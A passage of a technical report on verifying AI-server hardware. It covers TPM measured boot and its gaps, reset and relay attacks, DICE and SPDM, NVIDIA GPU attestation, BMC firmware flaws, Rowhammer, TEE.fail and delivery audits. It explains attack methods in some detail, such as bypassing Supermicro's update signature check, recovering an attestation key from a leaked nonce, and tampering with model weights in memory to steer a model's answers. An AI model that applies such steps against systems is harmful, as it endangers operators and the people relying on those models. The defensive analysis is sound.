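Lacko and Švenda built their recorder, TPMSpy, to test part of this without relying on the log. TPMSpy sits between the virtual machine and the software TPM, copies each command and passes it on. The researchers can then compare the copied commands with the system's log to find any dropped, added, altered or reordered entries, without modifying the system under test.

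Besides the 1,000 starts of each systemd version, which used the NixOS version of Linux, they recorded Ubuntu, Fedora and Windows 11. The recordings exposed several inconsistencies in what systemd measured:

- Before version 248, systemd's boot loader already extended PCR 8 with the kernel's startup options. Its developers had added this in 2016 but did not document it until version 248, so a verifier would have found a measurement with no official explanation.
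- On Fedora 43, with the kernel and its startup files combined in one image, an expected measurement of the startup options in PCR 12 was missing. PCR 15 received one measurement where the documentation suggested there would be more.
- The measurement of the disk encryption key appeared in PCR 15 only after the researchers switched on a separate option.

These are ordinary software inconsistencies, but they can weaken security indirectly. A verifier that follows the documentation may reject healthy servers. If the operator then ignores the register that caused the rejections, the verifier will also miss a malicious change in it.

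Similar problems occur outside virtual machines. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, by the security blogger mjg59, describes a log whose replay did not match the value in PCR 7, the register for the secure boot settings. The log contained an unexpected entry related to Boot Guard. Until someone explains such a mismatch, a verifier cannot tell whether the machine enforced secure boot.

An attacker can also exploit a part that isn't measured. Tboot is an open-source program that uses Intel's processor features to start and measure an operating system. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that the measurement of tboot covered its code but left out some writable data that influenced how the code ran. An attacker who changed that data could falsify later measurements. The researchers wrote a patch, which is now part of tboot.

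An operator could run its own server software under a recorder like TPMSpy before each release and base its attestation policy on the result. As Lacko and Švenda acknowledge, this would not reveal a component that the system never measured, because no measurement of it would reach the TPM. They propose analysing the code to work out which measurements to expect, or checking that every piece of code loaded into memory was measured. UEFI firmware is the hardest part to check this way. Its makers usually keep the source closed and do not document how it uses the TPM, so for PCRs 0 to 7 Lacko and Švenda could only look for unexpected changes between runs.

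### Attacks on the TPM itself

An attacker who can reset the TPM without resetting the whole server can recreate the values a clean startup would produce while malicious software keeps running.

Han and colleagues found that malicious software with administrator rights could exploit sleep modes to clear a TPM's registers and forge their contents, without anyone touching the machine. A sleeping computer cuts power to its TPM, so the operating system is supposed to have the TPM save its registers first. Under the older TPM 1.2 standard, a TPM that woke without a saved state stopped working until the next full reset. The TPM 2.0 documents expected the firmware to take corrective action but neither required it nor explained it in detail, which left some machines open to this attack. Manufacturers had to fix the flaw with new UEFI firmware for each product. AI servers have little use for sleep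 modes, so an operator can also disable them.

dotat.at's *TPM GPIO fail* describes another reset that needs only software. It affects discrete TPMs on some Intel-based boards whose UEFI firmware leaves certain chipset settings unlocked. The firmware can prevent the attack by locking those settings before it starts the boot loader.

Someone with physical access has more options. In *Not Discrete Enough*, researchers reset the discrete TPMs of a Lenovo laptop and a workstation with an ASRock motherboard, both running Windows 11 with BitLocker's default settings. They needed access to the motherboard and the ability to start their own operating system, and they decrypted each machine's disk within ten minutes. Bernhard Kauer discovered the weakness in a first-generation TPM in 2004.

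Encrypting the messages between the processor and the TPM prevents an attacker from reading an unsealed disk key from the connection, an attack that needs equipment that can cost about $10. Encryption does not prevent a reset attack, because the attacker sends the TPM valid commands after resetting it.

*Not Discrete Enough* recommends requiring a PIN or password on existing machines and putting the TPM inside the processor or chipset of new ones. A PIN protects a laptop well, but typing one into thousands of servers after every power cut is impractical. A data centre with discrete TPMs therefore has to rely more on locked racks, supervised maintenance and sensors that detect an opened case.

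TPMs inside the processor have failed as well. Researchers disturbed the voltage of AMD processors to break into the protected area that runs the firmware TPM, and defeated disk encryption even where the owner had set a PIN. The TPM-FAIL study (2020) found that signing times depended on secret data in Intel's firmware TPMs and in discrete TPMs from STMicroelectronics. Both companies released firmware updates. *Not Discrete Enough* reviews this work and still favours internal TPMs, on the grounds that their practical attack surface is much smaller. That argument is persuasive for a machine that a thief might hold for ten minutes. But a state that worries mainly about the processor's maker may reasonably prefer a discrete TPM from another company, in a server kept behind a locked door.

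A mistake in shared code can affect several manufacturers. The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code for TPM 2.0, and in 2025 an anonymous researcher reported that one of its functions could read beyond its intended memory (CVE-2025-2884). According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025), an attacker who can send commands to a vulnerable TPM might read sensitive data from its memory or disable it. The harm depends on the manufacturer's version of the code. If the exposed memory held a private attestation key, the attacker could use it to sign any PCR values.

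The Trusted Computing Group corrected its specification and reference code. Infineon, AMD and Qualcomm were among the affected manufacturers, and Infineon released firmware updates for the TPMs it listed. In October 2025 the CERT Coordination Center still listed the status of most of the 92 vendors as unknown, including Intel, NVIDIA and the TPM maker Nuvoton. CIRCL's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-2884 (GCVE-0-2025-2884)* (2025) lists no known exploitation as of June 2025. An operator should still check the TPM's own firmware version, because a TPM with this flaw can continue to produce quotes that look normal.

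### Changes after startup

A fresh nonce proves that the TPM signed a quote recently, but the measurements in the quote may be months old. Suppose a server sends a quote every hour during a three-month training run, and an intruder exploits a flaw in its kernel in the second week. The quotes will still match the reference values. If the intruder also writes new UEFI firmware to the flash chip, the change can appear in the TPM's measurements only when the server next restarts.

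The operator can restart servers more often and have Linux measure programs and other files as the server opens them. Neither step exposes code that an intruder injects into the memory of a running program.

Even during startup, a hash identifies a piece of code without recording what the code does. Peacock, the system that Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues presented in January 2026, adds a record of behaviour. UEFI firmware gives drivers and boot loaders a set of services, such as loading a program or reading a stored setting. Version 2.10 of the UEFI specification defines 65 of them, and software finds each one through an entry in a table. Some malware changes a table entry so that calls reach the malware first. Peacock uses the same technique for defence:

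1. The manufacturer or operator builds a Peacock driver into the UEFI firmware, where it has to load before any third-party driver.
2. The driver routes every service through itself and logs each caller, request and result. It raises an alert if a driver outside its approved list changes the table.
3. It extends a PCR with the hash of each log entry.
4. Once the operating system is running, another program sends the log and a quote to a central server. The server checks the log against the quote and then searches the entries for suspicious behaviour.

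The researchers tested Peacock on four known bootkits, malicious programs that run before the operating system, and it detected all four. Glupteba changed the table entry for loading programs. BlackLotus started a Linux boot loader on a Windows machine. LoJax was set to run just before the operating system and then searched the disks for a Windows installation. MosaicRegressor marked infected machines with a stored setting called "fTA". The main tests ran in virtual machines, but the researchers also installed the driver on one physical computer and noticed no change in how it started.

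Four detections out of four is a good result for a first test, but the published rules look for traits that analysts had already described, such as the name "fTA". A new bootkit would be a harder test. Some rules also match legitimate boot loaders, so an analyst has to check the alerts. Peacock's driver has the same privileges as the malware it monitors, so the malware could interfere with it. The driver also cannot protect against code that ran before it. An intruder in the operating system could stop the log from being sent, although a missing log would itself be suspicious. Peacock monitors only the startup phase, so it would not have detected the intruder in the second week of the training run.

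### A quote from another machine

A verifier receives quotes over a network and cannot determine which machine produced them. A malicious server can therefore pass the verifier's nonce to a healthy server and return that server's quote as its own. The signature, nonce and PCR values are all correct, so a verifier that accepts any TPM with a valid manufacturer's certificate approves the malicious server.

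A verifier can use an operator's record of its servers' endorsement keys to identify the server whose TPM answered, but still does not know whether the customer's work is running on that server.

*Proof of Cloud* (October 2025) addresses this problem for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from whoever runs the physical server. The processor signs a report of the code in the virtual machine, but the report does not show where the processor is. Location matters because Intel and AMD do not promise protection against someone who actively tampers with the hardware. Researchers have carried out such attacks with equipment costing less than $1,000, and some of the attacks extracted the keys that sign the reports.

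A dishonest operator could therefore run a customer's virtual machine on a server in its own workshop and forward the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server elsewhere. If both servers run the same software, their PCR values match and the two reports seem to belong together. *Proof of Cloud* calls this a "mix-and-match" attack and proposes to prevent it by tying both reports to one machine. The version for a server that the customer's operator controls works as follows:

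1. At startup, the server measures its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and its virtual TPM program. The measurements go into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement that names this key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the key into the report that the processor signs.
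4. The verifier checks both reports, the nonces, the measurements and the hash. It also checks that the cloud provider has certified the physical TPM as one of its own.

A quote relayed from a different server would be signed with a different key, whose hash would not match the one in the processor's report. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and found the added delay small enough for practical use. They also proved in a formal model that the scheme resists an attacker who controls all the software on the physical server.

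The proof assumes that the cloud provider guards its buildings and does not tamper with its hardware. The TPM does not sense where it is, so the evidence of location is the provider's certificate. If thieves moved a certified server to another building with its keys intact, its quotes would remain valid. The paper describes location checks based on network delays or GPS as too imprecise or dependent on extra hardware. For machines outside the cloud, it suggests certificates from a trusted authority, combined with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. A state with its own data centre could do this itself, and would then depend on its own staff and guards instead of a foreign provider.

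### Changes that a TPM reliably catches

In a draft guide to measuring the BIOS, the US standards institute NIST (2011) gave two scenarios where someone has changed either the BIOS code or its settings. A TPM is well suited to detecting both kinds of change if the processor protects the first measurement and the operator has reference values from a trustworthy source.

Suppose someone intercepts a server in a warehouse and writes altered UEFI firmware to its flash chip without the maker's signing key. If they changed the initial boot block, Boot Guard's verified mode stops it from running. If they changed later firmware that the server measures, PCR 0 no longer matches and the verifier can withhold work from the machine. Turning off secure boot, changing the boot order or installing an outdated boot loader also leaves an unexpected value in a PCR.

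The operator can detect all of these changes at every restart, on thousands of servers, without opening any of them. To hide a change, an attacker also has to corrupt the code that takes the first measurement, defeat the TPM, relay another machine's quote or alter the verifier's reference values.

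## Management controllers, GPUs and other parts with their own firmware

The TPM's record begins with the first code that the main processor runs. The baseboard management controller (BMC), the GPUs and many network cards have their own processors, which load and start their own firmware. The main processor never runs this firmware and often cannot read it. The BMC may have been running for days before the first measurement reaches the TPM.

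PCR 2 records the drivers that add-in cards supply for the main processor, but not a GPU's own firmware, which is separate code that stays on the card. Someone who replaced that firmware and left the driver alone would not change PCR 2, so an unchanged value does not show that the firmware is intact. The Trusted Computing Group's firmware profile lets UEFI firmware request a device's measurement of itself and add it to the TPM's record. This helps only if malicious firmware on the device cannot fake the measurement in the way that iLOBleed faked its version number.

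Each device therefore needs its own root of trust, which measures the firmware before it runs. The root of trust can be unchangeable code inside the device's chip or a separate security chip, like the ERoTs on the DGX B200. A verifier can then request these measurements from the device, much as it would from a TPM.

### DICE: a key that depends on the firmware

The Trusted Computing Group's standard for this is DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). It gives a chip a signing key that changes whenever its firmware changes, and needs no PCRs. Details vary between chips, but a typical device works as follows.

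1. At the factory, the maker gives the device a random secret. Only the startup code, which nobody can rewrite, has access to it.
2. At every start, this code derives an identity key pair from the secret. The pair is always the same, and the maker has signed a certificate for its public half.
3. The startup code hashes the firmware and combines the hash with the secret.
4. From the result it derives a second key pair, the attestation key. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate containing the public attestation key and the firmware's hash.
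5. It locks away the secret and the private identity key and starts the firmware, which receives only the attestation key.

The combination in step 3 is

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))

UDS is the unique device secret, and CDI is the compound device identifier, from which the attestation key is derived. HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret. The toy rule from measured boot can stand in for HMAC: key = (7 × secret + firmware hash) mod 101.

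| Device | Secret | Firmware hash | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A with genuine firmware | 23 | 30 | 90 |
| GPU A with altered firmware | 23 | 31 | 91 |
| GPU B with genuine firmware | 24 | 30 | 97 |

Altered firmware on GPU A still receives a working key, but the certificate for key 91 contains the hash of the altered firmware. The firmware cannot sign with key 90 because it has no access to the secret. Larger devices repeat the calculation for each layer of firmware, using the previous result in place of the secret.

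DICE is weaker against an intruder who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware while it is running. That firmware holds the real attestation key, so the intruder may be able to copy the key and sign false reports with it. An update that fixes the flaw changes the firmware's hash and therefore its key, so a verifier that stops accepting the old version will reject reports signed with the copied key.

### SPDM: a signed reply to a challenge

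The verifier also needs a common protocol for querying parts from different makers. The industry group DMTF publishes one called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). A typical exchange has five steps.

1. The requester, which may be the BMC or software on the main processor, agrees with the device on a protocol version and algorithms.
2. The device sends its certificates, which link its attestation key to the maker's root certificate.
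3. The requester sends a nonce and asks for the firmware measurements.
4. The device returns the measurements with a signature that also covers the nonce and the earlier messages. Someone who altered those messages to force a weaker algorithm would break the signature.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with the maker's reference values.

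An SPDM exchange resembles a TPM quote, but the reply describes only one device. The two sides can also use SPDM to agree on keys for an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's BlueField networking hardware supports both DICE and SPDM, according to *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026).

As with a TPM quote, firmware with a backdoor in the official release passes this check.

### Attestation of an NVIDIA GPU

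NVIDIA built attestation into its H100 generation of GPUs as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the server. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how it works from patents, presentations, experiments and the driver's kernel module, the only open-source part of the system.

1. A small security processor on the GPU starts early, through a secure boot of its own.
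2. The driver on the main processor sends it the firmware for another processor, which manages the GPU. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature and starts this firmware.
3. Software inside the customer's protected virtual machine asks for an attestation report. The report contains the GPU's identity, measurements of its firmware and its current security settings.
4. The GPU signs the report with a key that derives from an identity fixed in the silicon during manufacture.
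5. The software checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for the GPU firmware and the driver.
6. If everything matches the customer's policy, the virtual machine starts using the GPU.

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can install different GPU firmware or change the GPU's settings through the BMC. Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but the customer still needs the report to confirm the firmware version and the GPU's settings.

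The GPU restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt it, because NVIDIA considers it highly impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the connections inside. The connection between the main processor and the GPU is easier to reach, and the two sides encrypt data crossing it with keys they agree on through SPDM.

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to NVIDIA's patents, one processor on the GPU signs the report, but according to one of its presentations, a different processor does. The researchers could not determine which is right, although this is a basic fact about the root of trust. They concluded that the difference doesn't matter to users, since both processors are inside the trusted area. In conference slides, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to verifying NVIDIA's security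 claims.

The study covers a single H100 because NVIDIA had not yet enabled the feature for several GPUs together. A later mode, Protected PCIe, covers servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. According to Cybersecurity News, this mode also requires a main processor with a protected environment, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

A server with eight GPUs produces eight reports, in addition to the TPM's quote and the replies from other devices. If each GPU fails its check for a harmless reason once in a thousand attempts, the chance that all eight pass is 0.999<sup>8</sup>, or about 99.2%. In a data centre with 1,000 such servers, about eight would fail each round of checks for harmless reasons.

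### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Caliptra is an attempt to make the root of trust open to inspection. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The Caliptra project publishes the circuit design, the unchangeable startup code and the firmware. A chipmaker can build Caliptra into a processor, a GPU or a drive controller.

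When the chip powers on, Caliptra starts before the chip's other firmware. Its startup code checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware, derives a chain of DICE keys and records measurements of the code the rest of the chip is about to run. Caliptra can then sign replies to a verifier. Version 2 adds the quantum-resistant algorithms ML-DSA and ML-KEM. The design also lets the machine's owner add a second signature, so that Caliptra's firmware runs only if both the chipmaker and the owner have approved it. The second signature could be the most valuable feature for a state that wants control over updates, provided the chipmaker enables it.

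Caliptra's design is open, so anyone can read how it produces its reports, which removes the problem Gu and colleagues faced. The open design does not prove that a particular chip contains the published circuits, because a chipmaker or factory could alter them (case 6). The firmware around Caliptra is also usually closed.

A company can also support the project without using Caliptra in its current chips. The clearest example of a product with Caliptra is the AST2700, a BMC chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, which lists Caliptra among the chip's security features. AMD, Google and Microsoft have announced plans to use Caliptra in data-centre chips. The GPUs and guard chips in servers such as the DGX B200 use NVIDIA's own designs. A buyer should ask about each chip by model number, and ask who holds the owner's key.

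### How NVIDIA's researchers broke into AMI's BMC firmware

The flaws researchers have found in BMC firmware show most clearly why the root of trust needs to be outside it. NVIDIA's offensive security team reported the undocumented memory interface in AMI's code, mentioned earlier, as part of a larger study. The team reverse-engineered the firmware from a device without access to source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits for them.

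One set of flaws exposed login details. The BMC compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake, so a guess with more correct characters at the start took slightly longer to reject. An attacker could therefore work out an eight-character name of lower-case letters and digits one character at a time, in at most 36 × 8 = 288 guesses plus repeats to average out noise, instead of up to 36<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.8 trillion. With a valid name, the researchers could use a weakness known since 2013 to obtain a hash of the password, then test password guesses against it on their own computers.

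Other flaws required a login but then gave almost complete control. The BMC stored its encrypted passwords in a database alongside the decryption keys, and an interface let the team read both. The memory interface let them switch on a hidden download function, which they combined with another flaw to copy protected files.

The most serious vulnerability was a buffer overflow in the login code, which let the researchers run their own code without logging in. They found it easy to exploit because the firmware lacked protections that have been standard elsewhere for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses and preventing code from running in memory meant for data.

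The team reached the main server from the BMC by two routes. They used the remote keyboard and screen to change the boot loader's options, which gave them a command line in the operating system without a password. They also found an interface through which the BMC could read and write the flash chip that holds the server's UEFI firmware and settings. They used it to change the stored settings and turn off secure boot. NVIDIA confirmed this route on a real machine.

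At the next restart, a TPM would record the change to secure boot, but the intruder's code in the BMC would not appear in any PCR. If the intruder left the flash chip alone and used the BMC only to watch the screen or wait for an administrator's password, the TPM's quote would still match the expected values.

AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers. NVIDIA also published its own vulnerability notices, since many manufacturers use the same firmware. It advised operators to isolate BMCs on separate networks, install updates quickly and ask suppliers how they build and test the code. The study is reassuring because it shows that a skilled team can find serious mistakes in compiled firmware, but it doesn't prove that the team found all of them. A buyer without such a team has to rely on someone who has one.

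### Supermicro's signature checks and an exploited AMI flaw

A signature check on updates should stop an intruder from permanently installing malicious BMC firmware. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described two ways to bypass this check on Supermicro servers. Binarly's work began with CVE-2024-10237, an earlier flaw that NVIDIA's team had found and Supermicro had tried to fix.

The BMC checked an update in three steps. It read Supermicro's public key from its flash chip, looked in the update for a table of the regions that the signature covered, and then hashed those regions and checked the signature. The weakness was that the table was part of the file under inspection. An attacker could proceed as follows:

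1. Take a genuine update and copy its signed regions to an unused part of the file.
2. Put malicious code where the genuine regions used to be.
3. Add a false table that directs the check to the copies.

The BMC then hashed the genuine code, found a valid signature and installed the malicious code. The attacker did not need Supermicro's private key.

Supermicro's first fix added restrictions on the table, but Binarly found that a false table could still pass, a flaw now tracked as CVE-2025-7937. The second flaw, CVE-2025-6198, uses a similar trick with a different table on other boards. Binarly reported that it also defeats the BMC's root of trust, the feature that should reject altered firmware when the BMC starts. Both attacks require administrator access to the BMC, but an attacker who already has it can use them to make that access last. Supermicro released new firmware and said it knew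 of no malicious use of the flaws.

These findings matter beyond one manufacturer because server specifications often list a hardware root of trust, which doesn't protect the firmware if it checks the wrong bytes. A buyer can ask whether independent researchers have tested the update check and whether a separate chip measures the whole BMC firmware after installation.

Attackers have used a flaw in AMI's firmware to get the access that such attacks need. CVE-2024-54085, which Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025, lets someone on the network manage a server without a password. The firmware accepted some requests without a login if they appeared to come from the server itself. It checked this partly by reading a line of text in the request, where an attacker could write the expected address. AMI issued a fix the same month, but each server maker then had to adapt and release it for its own machines.

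On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA's entry doesn't describe the attacks, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw against an AI data centre. Malicious BMC firmware could also remain on a rented server when the provider passes the machine to the next customer, a type of attack that Eclypsium described in 2019 and called Cloudborne.

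### Eclypsium and NVIDIA's demonstration on a running model

The University of Toronto experiment showed that one flipped bit could ruin a model's accuracy, but it did not show whether an attacker could change a model's answers selectively. *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, which Eclypsium published in October 2026, reports a demonstration that addresses this question more directly. NVIDIA took part in the work, according to Garland's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) on Eclypsium's website.

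The demonstration ran on an NVIDIA platform. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must already control the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system, and certain protections must be switched off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change code and data in the server's memory.

The attack takes place after software has verified the model's files and loaded the weights into memory, where a component with enough privilege changes them. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the verified files and what is producing the answers. The files on the drive remain intact, so checking their signatures again would not reveal the change.

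By changing a model's weights remotely, the researchers raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such an attack can take less than a minute, and the model's users would not notice it.

Two altered answers show that an attacker can steer a model in this way, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker could do it, or of whether the changes would spoil other answers and so attract attention. An attacker might also find it easier to break into the host machine, and would then not need the BMC or the DPU. Geller reports that Eclypsium considers the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers, the easiest target.

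NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium answered that the protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. These positions are compatible because the demonstration assumes that the relevant protections are off. The risk to an operator therefore depends on how its servers are configured. One protection to check is the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a part of the main processor that limits which areas of memory each device can reach.

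Both companies have something to sell. Eclypsium markets a service for checking the GPUs, servers and BMCs in AI data centres, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's Inception programme for start-ups ten months before the demonstration. NVIDIA had just introduced a security platform. However, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible. The mechanism also follows from how the hardware works, because a device that can write to memory can change a model stored there. The companies' interests are a better reason to question how likely the attack is than whether it is possible.

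If the attacker had installed altered firmware on the DPU, attestation could expose it the next time the DPU started, before the server received a model to run. But if the attacker had instead exploited a flaw in genuine DPU firmware, every firmware measurement would still match its expected value.

### GPU Rowhammer and checks made only at startup

An attacker may be able to change memory without controlling any firmware. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in closely packed rows. Rapidly reading the same rows many thousands of times can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits that the attacker has no permission to write. This attack is called Rowhammer, and researchers studied it on ordinary computer memory for a decade before applying it to GPUs.

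TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025) reports that GPUHammer, the Toronto team's attack of July 2025, was the first Rowhammer attack on GPU memory. The team used an RTX A6000, a workstation card. At that stage, the attack mainly threatened data on the GPU. For example, one customer could attack the model of another sharing the same card.

*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes how two independent teams went further, flipping bits in the memory of two older NVIDIA cards to gain full control of the main processor's memory, and so of the whole machine. The attacker only needs to be able to run a program on the GPU. The attack works only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings. An operator can therefore block it by turning the IOMMU on, and PCR 1, which records firmware settings, may help to confirm that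 the setting has not changed back.

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair small errors. The usual form corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two, but it can miss three or more. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that a further attack in September 2026, GPUThor, cast doubt on whether ECC is sufficient. ECC is still worth having because it makes attacks harder and its error counts can alert an operator to an unusual number of bit flips.

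These results don't apply directly to a large AI server, because the attacks targeted cards with GDDR memory, while the GPUs in a DGX B200 use high-bandwidth memory, which sits inside the GPU's package. The results do show that a check at startup can't detect every attack. Rowhammer can corrupt the model in memory without changing a firmware file or starting a new program, so the TPM's quote and the GPU's report can both still be correct.

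Since repeated attestation returns the same startup measurements, an operator would need other checks to detect later changes. The operator could periodically hash the weights in GPU memory, or ask several servers a fixed set of questions and compare the answers. Either check could expose crude changes, but an intruder who controls the host could report the expected hash, and comparing answers would not reveal a change that affects only questions outside the test set.

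### TEE.fail and forged attestation

An attacker with physical access can steal the key that signs the evidence. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed this in October 2025 with the TEE.fail attack. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area, such as those Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create for confidential virtual machines.

The researchers built an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals passing between them. The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who controls the server's software can therefore learn which encrypted values correspond to which data and recognise them when they reappear.

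That was enough to recover a signing key. In the elliptic-curve signatures that Intel's attestation uses, the signer chooses a new secret number *k* for each signature. With *h* for the hash of the message, *d* for the private key and *n* for a public constant, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k* mod *n*

Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

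*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

In an example with *n* = 101, *h* = 12, *r* = 30 and *s* = 82, the memory traffic reveals that *k* is 5. Then *s* × *k* − *h* is 398, which leaves a remainder of 95 when divided by *n*. Dividing by 30 in this arithmetic means multiplying by 64, because 30 × 64 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 95 by 64 gives 6,080, which leaves a remainder of 20, the private key.

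The researchers used Intel's real attestation keys to sign false reports, which Intel's verification software accepted as coming from a fully updated machine. A customer would have believed that a virtual machine was protected by TDX when it was not.

The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. The software that checks the GPU's report runs inside the protected virtual machine, and the customer trusts its result because the main processor attests to that software. Once an attacker can forge the processor's report, the customer can no longer tell what software is checking the GPU, or whether the attested GPU is the one running the workload.

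Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA said physical controls can reduce the risk. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another interposer attack, which feeds old encrypted data back to the processor. It too requires both physical access and control of the server.

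The vendors' position leaves a state that rents confidential machines abroad most exposed, because the provider has the access that the attack needs. A state with its own data centre still faces a risk during delivery. Someone who held a server for long enough in transit could in principle extract its attestation key, remove the interposer and send the machine on. The firmware would be genuine and the board would carry no extra part, but the attacker could forge that processor's reports until Intel revoked or replaced the key.

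## Audits and inspections of delivered servers

Remote attestation cannot detect the theft of an attestation key during delivery, and it can miss an extra chip that only monitors signals on the board. Inspectors have to examine the delivered server and its shipping records to find such tampering.

### Who carries out the audit

A supplier's own auditors have the most information. They can compare a board with its design files, trace a part to its maker and take samples from the production line. But the supplier would lose sales if the auditors found a backdoor, and it decides whether anyone else reads their report.

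The data centre's staff can examine every server delivered and repeat the checks for as long as the machine is in use. They rarely have the board layouts or chip designs, so they often have to judge a part without knowing exactly what it should look like. They want to find tampering more than the supplier does, but a discovery could delay the opening or embarrass whoever chose the supplier. In a hypothetical case that Diamond and colleagues use to illustrate counterfeits, managers press the IT department to install new servers quickly, so it works nights and weekends with help from the reseller's own technicians.

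An outside firm can bring X-ray equipment and experience with many products, but it sees only the machines and documents that its client provides. It also has an incentive to play down problems if it hopes for more work from the supplier, or to exaggerate them if it sells security monitoring. The buyer gets the most from an outside audit by hiring the firm directly, choosing which machines are inspected and owning the report.

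Even an in-person audit can fail if the auditors rely on appearances. In March 2026, the US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described an alleged scheme to smuggle AI servers to China. Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to hide that the real servers were gone. The manufacturer audited the customer's stock in August 2025, and the US Department of Commerce later arranged its own inspection. According to the indictment, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer before that inspection to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

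These are allegations, and Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 the court had postponed the trial of one defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. If the allegations are true, an inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching on a few machines and sending their TPMs a challenge. Supermicro's board ran its own inquiry, led by two directors with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. The team reviewed the transactions in the indictment and "a selection" of other customers, so its findings depend partly on how it chose those customers.

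### An acceptance audit step by step

The US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends an automated test of every delivered machine. The test checks that secure boot is on, that the TPM is active and that the machine's parts match its platform certificate, the manufacturer's signed list of its components. A fuller audit adds physical checks and might proceed as follows.

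1. **Custody records and seals.** Staff compare the shipping documents with the route they expected, and the seals with the numbers and photographs that the factory sent separately. An unexplained week in a warehouse may be the only clue that someone extracted a processor's attestation key. An intact seal is weaker evidence, because a skilled intruder may be able to replace it.
2. **Component inventory.** Staff connect the server to an isolated network and start it from their own copy of an operating system. A program then lists the processors, memory, drives and cards, with their serial numbers and firmware versions.
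3. **Comparison with the platform certificate.** A second program checks the inventory against the manufacturer's signed list.
4. **Firmware in the flash chips.** A technician disconnects the power, attaches a reader to each accessible flash chip and copies its contents. Staff compare the hash of the code with the supplier's reference value, leaving out areas for settings and serial numbers, which differ between machines. This avoids asking a BMC about its own firmware, which an implant like iLOBleed can misreport. It doesn't reach firmware stored inside a chip's package.
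5. **Board inspection.** Staff photograph and X-ray the circuit boards and compare them with the supplier's layout or with a board they already trust.
6. **Network monitoring.** The server runs test jobs for days or weeks while staff record every connection it attempts, including those from the BMC's own network port. A backdoor that waits for a date or a signal may send nothing during the test.
7. **Repeat checks after repairs.** A replacement part has its own supply chain, and the technician who fits it has had access to the inside of the machine. Staff therefore repeat the relevant checks before the server returns to work.

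Buyers have to prepare for much of this before ordering. NSA warns that a server's TPM is typically an optional extra, and some manufacturers also make the platform certificate optional. NSA advises buyers to state in the contract that they will treat any machine that fails the test as defective and return it. That is sensible for a wrong memory module, but a state that suspects deliberate tampering may want to keep the machine as evidence.

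### How a platform certificate works

The manufacturer creates the certificate when it builds the server. The certificate lists the server's parts and identifies the endorsement key of its TPM, so nobody can pass off one server's certificate as another's.

1. The program verifies the signature on the certificate against the manufacturer's root certificate, which the buyer should obtain separately.
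2. It confirms that the TPM in the machine is the one that the certificate names.
3. It reads the maker, model and serial number of each part and reports any that differ from the list.

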